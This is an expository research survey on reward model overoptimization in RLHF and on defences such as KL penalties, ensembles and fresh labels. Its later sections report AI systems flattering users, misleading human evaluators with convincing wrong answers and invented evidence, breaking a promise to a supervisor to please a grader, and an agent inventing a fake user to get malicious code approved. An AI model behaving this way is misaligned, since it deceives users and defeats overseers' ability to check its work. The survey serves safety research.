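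When the proxy reward is light-tailed, raising its average by a large amount requires a large KL divergence from the original model. For example, if the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under the original model, raising its average by 10 takes at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality and the proxy's error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

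Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. If the Llama model gave the best one they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by 13 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

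Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which may seem strange if errors in real reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because the features that a reward model overrates often make a response worse. In that case their theorem does not apply, and the penalty may not help. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, but the cap can create its own error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

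*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall in true reward geometrically, without assuming anything about random errors. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which reward increases fastest. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face.

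Suppose the proxy increases fastest to the east and true reward increases fastest 60° north of east. One step east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to true reward. The policy then reaches a wall running southeast. Each step southeast along the wall still adds 0.71 to the proxy but lowers true reward by 0.26. True reward starts to fall at the wall, although neither reward function has changed.

This picture leads to a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle between the two directions is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is sure to raise true reward only if φ + θ is less than 90°. Training should therefore stop as soon as

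$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

where $J_1$ is the average proxy reward, $\eta_i$ is the point representing policy $\pi_i$, and $R_1$ is the proxy reward written as a vector, keeping only the directions in which policies can move. In the example, the proxy gains 0.71 per step along the wall. That is less than sin 60° = 0.87, so training stops at the wall.

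Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and the rule prevented the fall every time. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward function within the angle θ could fall. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If a developer underestimates θ, the rule no longer guarantees that true reward won't fall. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which takes a lot of computation and is noisy in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues did not test the rule on language models.

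Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method finds the number of samples at which true reward peaks in best-of-n sampling. They tested it on summaries after corrupting the proxy's highest scores. They also tuned a softer form of best-of-n, which favors high-scoring responses without always choosing the top one, and found that its advantage over ordinary best-of-n grew with n.

### Combining several reward models

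A single reward model may give a bad response a high score by accident. Other models trained separately may not make the same mistake, so a developer can train k of them and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing this:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

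The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight λ, so a response loses reward when the models disagree about it. Here are invented scores from five reward models for two responses, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

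B ranks higher under the mean because of one unusually high score, while A ranks higher under the other two formulas. If all five models had given B a 4, B would have ranked higher under all three.

Coste and colleagues used simulated labels, as Gao and colleagues had. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labelers. Each ensemble had five reward models that were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

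In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, scoring responses by the lowest reward in an ensemble, or by the mean reward minus a variance penalty, led to no overoptimization, with or without label noise. Scoring by the mean alone did lead to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

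Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two conservative formulas reduced it but did not eliminate it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. During training on noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean and about 20% when it optimized the variance-penalized reward. The policy was apparently finding responses that some models overrated, and the variance penalty discouraged this.

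Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Two of the three tasks, Reddit summarization and helpful dialogue, used human preference data. The third was to write news summaries consistent with the source, and its reward models learned from labels of whether one text follows from another.

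The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on test data, with standard deviations of about 1 percentage point or less. But on the two preference tasks, models with different pretraining chose a different best response from 16 candidates more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, with a still larger reward model as the judge. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores also fell least often for ensembles with different pretraining. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as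 the ensembles, and evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those data, showed more cases in which quality declined.

The researchers also found patterns in the responses that every member of the ensemble rewarded. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dialogue data were lists, but after training with an ensemble the share was roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the number of claims that could be wrong. Neither a variance penalty nor taking the minimum score can discourage a pattern that all the models overrate, because the models don't disagree about it. Ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where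 all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from what each could count as an error. Coste and colleagues measured success with the same gold model that produced the labels, so any systematic preference in those labels counted as correct. The noise they added was random, so it gave a policy no consistent bias to exploit. Human comparisons contain slight preferences, such as one for longer summaries, that every reward model in an ensemble can learn and optimization then magnifies. An ensemble also cannot correct errors that the labelers share.

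The two studies also trained their policies differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at each KL coefficient, while Coste and colleagues tracked scores over a fixed number of steps. A policy that is still improving at a given KL may not yet have learned the exploits available there. The findings are compatible, however. Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models, and Coste and colleagues also needed a KL penalty to stop overoptimization completely in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues provide the better guide to practice because they used human preferences and inspected the output, although they relied on models rather than people as judges.

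### Changing the reward or the data

An ensemble of five reward models scores every response five times. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed weight-averaged reward models (WARM), an alternative that needs less computation. The developer fine-tunes several reward models, averages their parameters, and uses the single model that results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that Ramé and colleagues found WARM outperformed ensembles. In their own simulated experiments, which averaged models trained on data from different rounds, Wolf and colleagues found little difference between weight averaging and ensembles except at moderate KL. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that research on weight averaging has covered only models with shared pretraining, while differences in pretraining were the kind of diversity that helped most in their tests.

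The worst-case and variance-penalized formulas are examples of pessimism, which means lowering a response's score when its reward is uncertain. Pessimism doesn't require an ensemble. AdvPO, a 2024 method described by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates uncertainty from the last layer of one reward model and trains the policy against a pessimistic reward within the plausible range. It needs the reward model's training data, which developers using someone else's model often don't have. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling, drawing on curiosity research, in which an agent gets a bonus for exploring the unfamiliar. For DPO-style training, Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that adding the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss has a pessimistic effect. In the earlier example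 with three responses, DPO's loss allowed the policy to give an unlabeled response 99.8% of the probability. The added loss penalizes this shift, because it rises from 0.7 when a preferred response has a probability of one half to 6.9 when the probability is 0.001.

Developers often add up several rewards for different aspects of quality, and each can be overoptimized at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that these "proxy points" shift when the component rewards are correlated. They locate a proxy point by training policies against the reward and noting the score at which true quality begins to fall. Their method then uses these scores as limits. During training, it adjusts the weight on each component through Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that respond to whether a constraint is met,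 to keep each component within its limit. They report better evaluation performance, and they also developed a version that searches for the proxy points during a single run. Both versions require measuring true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model by comparing several training runs with a gold model and taking the most cautious limit.

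Fresh comparisons attack the problem more directly, because they cover the responses that the policy has learned to give. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

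so the predicted gain over a single round is βd log k. With the coefficients invented earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round covering d = 4 yields a quality of 1.2, while four rounds of d = 1 yield 4. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail for very short rounds, since the formula does not hold near d = 0. More rounds also do nothing about the losses to ordinary noise that α reflects.

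Wolf and colleagues tested collecting new labels repeatedly over four rounds, with simulated labels for 1,000 instructions per round and a small policy of 410 million parameters. After one round, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL, although some overoptimization remained and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far and restarting the policy from the reference policy each round. When training instead continued from the latest policy, the policy failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula also describes a policy that continues from round to round, but with short periods of training. Wolf and colleagues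 trained for 6,000 steps in each round, long enough to do lasting damage before new labels arrived.

Ono and colleagues compared several of these defences with a new one, SignCert-PO. Their training algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. An error does most harm when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average. For each response, SignCert-PO calculates how small a change to the reward model's final layer would move it to the other side:

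$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

Here $A_j$ is the response's score minus the group average, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the response, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. SignCert-PO multiplies the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε sets how cautious the method is. A response with a small Δ_j has little influence or pushes training in the opposite direction.

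This table gives the percentage of cases in which the trained policy beat a human-written or reference response, according to a gold model:

| Method | Reddit, Pythia 1B | Reddit, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reddit, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 47.9 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 42.3 |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 46.9 |
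| Behavior-supported regularization | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 50.8 |

No defence performed best in every test. On AlpacaFarm, SignCert-PO raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate by only about 3 percentage points over the policy before reinforcement learning, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 11, from 37.8% to 48.6%. The ensemble was at a disadvantage because it used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable. Both labels and verdicts were simulated, and the researchers chose every method's settings using the gold model's verdicts, which a developer without a reliable judge could not do. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When the KL coefficient was only 0.001, its gold score collapsed, as it did under standard training.

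Recent open reward models still have many errors to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs consisting of a good response and one altered to exploit the reward model. The models' average rates of preferring the good response ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response only 21% of the time when the altered one had its expressions of uncertainty removed. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Gao and colleagues had found larger reward models more robust, but their models differed only in size, whereas these came from different developers.

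## When human approval itself is exploited, and what this implies for RLHF

The defences above try to stop a policy from exploiting differences between the reward model's scores and people's judgments. They do nothing about mistakes in the judgments themselves, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their experiments. Write $r$ for a response's proxy reward, $h$ for the score that labelers' judgments imply, and $u$ for the score it deserves by the standard people actually care about. The reward's total error is then

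$$r - u = (r - h) + (h - u)$$

Experiments with a gold reward model measure only $r - h$, because they treat $h$ as the truth. With real people, $h - u$ is rarely zero, as the robot hand and the copied summaries showed. More comparisons, larger reward models and ensembles can reduce only $r - h$.

### Longer answers

Length bias is easy to measure, and it can involve both kinds of error. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with minimal edits. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model had learned to overrate length. People may have a milder bias of the same kind, though improvements made by cutting may just be harder to notice.

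A longer summary can also be better, because it covers more of the post. Length differences explained about a third of RLHF's advantage over supervised learning at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, people still preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *A Long Way to Go*. In three settings, including answers to technical questions, most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning, though language models judged that improvement and may have the same bias toward length. The researchers traced the problem mainly to reward models that had learned length biases from the preference data. Gao and colleagues also mention optimized policies that wrote very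 long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Developers can correct for a known length bias, but a policy can still exploit other features, some of which are much harder to measure than length. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO's training objective, the policies still overoptimized.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is one way a model can exploit human approval. A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy, and detecting this can require knowing the right answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed about 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses and found that agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred.

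They then tested choices between truthful and sycophantic responses, using 266 common misconceptions. A user stated the misconception, and the researchers compared a well-written sycophantic response that endorsed it with truthful ones. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, preferred the sycophantic response to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a truthful response that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time. People, whose judgments the reward model was supposed to imitate, made similar errors. They usually preferred the helpful correction too, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

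Optimizing against this reward model during reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model selected more sycophantic responses than it did when the prompt included a request for truthful answers. The policy was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

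In spring 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

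Offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. The rollout finished on April 25, and the full rollback began three days later. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

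OpenAI described its assessment as early and did not attribute the change to the thumbs ratings alone, so the episode is weak evidence about any single reward signal. It is better evidence about how well A/B tests detect this kind of exploitation, because the tests measured approval, as did part of the reward. A test that shares the training signal's bias is likely to show an improvement when a policy exploits that bias.

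### Errors that evaluators miss

Users of the withdrawn GPT-4o could recognize its flattery once they saw enough of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) asked whether ordinary RLHF can also make wrong answers harder to recognize. The paper calls this "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because nobody designed the training to produce it.

The researchers used two tasks on which they could check correctness independently. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. They used PPO to train Llama-2-7B for question answering and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of arguments for this task and one on general chatbot preferences.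 Programs earned their reward by passing the two simplest available tests, without a learned reward model. These tests imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They could write and run their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. In all three setups, correctness barely increased, while approval rose and the evaluators made more mistakes:

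| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time.

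After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Training made convincing outputs more likely, including some that were wrong, and this doesn't require an intention to deceive.

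Most people would need about fifteen minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so with only three minutes, the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. More time might have reduced the effect. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the effect either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. They didn't test other tasks, more skilled evaluators or more detailed forms of feedback, so the result may not extend to those cases.

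Researchers tried to detect an RLHF model's wrong programs from its internal activations. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but theirs did little better than chance on the RLHF model. Developers who test detectors only on models built to mislead may therefore overestimate how well those detectors would catch errors that ordinary training produces.

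### The argument against relying on RLHF alone

Critics of RLHF combine results like these into a general argument:

1. RLHF trains a policy on a proxy for what people want.
2. Stronger optimization finds more of the proxy's errors.
3. The people overseeing the training miss some of those errors.

They conclude that developers cannot rely on RLHF alone to align more capable systems.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separates tractable problems, which developers could solve within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which require a different approach or additional safeguards. The tractable problems include reward models that generalize badly from correct labels and labelers who make simple mistakes for lack of time or care. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge difficult tasks well, models'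 ability to mislead them, and reward hacking that results from optimizing any imperfect proxy. In the notation above, better RLHF methods can reduce $r - h$ and the part of $h - u$ caused by carelessness, but not the part caused by the limits of human judgment.

RLHF optimizes a proxy, but a proxy can still be useful. Light optimization improved quality in experiments by Stiennon et al. and by Gao et al. An imperfect proxy is therefore a reason to limit optimization rather than abandon RLHF.

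Better reward models also reduce the harm from optimization, as Gao and colleagues' results with larger proxies suggest. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by 1.1. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single labeler. But all these gains are in predicting the labels, so a reward model that perfectly predicted the judgments of Wen and colleagues' evaluators would still approve the wrong answers they approved.

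The claim that overseers miss errors is the most open to change, because people can get help. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate quickly and accurately. Other proposals include breaking a task into easier parts, having a model write tests or criticize an answer, and having two models debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on the collection of passages and questions that Wen and colleagues used. Human judges who couldn't see the passage answered 88% of questions correctly after reading a debate between two models, compared with 60% without help. Optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate.

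That is nearly the opposite of what happened when a single model argued for its own answer. A plausible reason is that each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. Debaters could also support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the passage, which rules out some of the fabrication that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assisted evaluation do not test their methods on subtle, misleading errors, so the benefits of assistance under strong optimization are uncertain.

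The argument is a fairly strong case against using RLHF by itself. It is weaker as a prediction that training on human feedback must fail, because that prediction depends on oversight improving more slowly than models' ability to produce convincing errors. Experiments with fixed evaluators can't show whether this will happen, and debate experiments have so far shown only that helping evaluators can work on one kind of task.

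### Models that respond to their grader

Much of the newer evidence comes from reinforcement learning that doesn't use a learned preference model. Developers now train models heavily on coding and similar tasks, where a program can check the result. Such a check is also a proxy, and Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows that models can exploit it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models trained this way adapt to what they believe the grader rewards. They took several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these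 preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but would fail its task if it kept the promise.

At a late stage of training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test with neutral choices of coding style showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model more strongly favored the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers at later stages, while its behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

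The grader in these documents was a code grader, so the experiment doesn't show that learned preference models produce the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and safety training might have changed the results. But their definition of a grader includes reward models, and the mechanism they propose is general, because working out what the grader rewards earns a high score under almost any reward.

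A policy that anticipates its grader would undermine fresh labels as a defence. New feedback stopped the Atari exploits because the labeler could see them, but this kind of policy behaves well wherever the grader can tell the difference, so the new data contain no bad behavior to correct. It also comes close to adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues expected would cause their curves to stop holding.

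Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, raised similar concerns in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) credits Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, with calling RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because training gives a model an incentive to score highly without teaching it to want to help people. That reason applies to any graded training. Christiano's main example, an AI agent that invented a fake user to win approval for malicious code during a safety evaluation, did not involve a policy exploiting a learned reward model.

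Christiano also put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. That forecast depends on how quickly AI advances and what goals it acquires, and measurements of overoptimization cannot test either. His view of the remedies is more closely related to the evidence here. According to Patel's (2026) introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.
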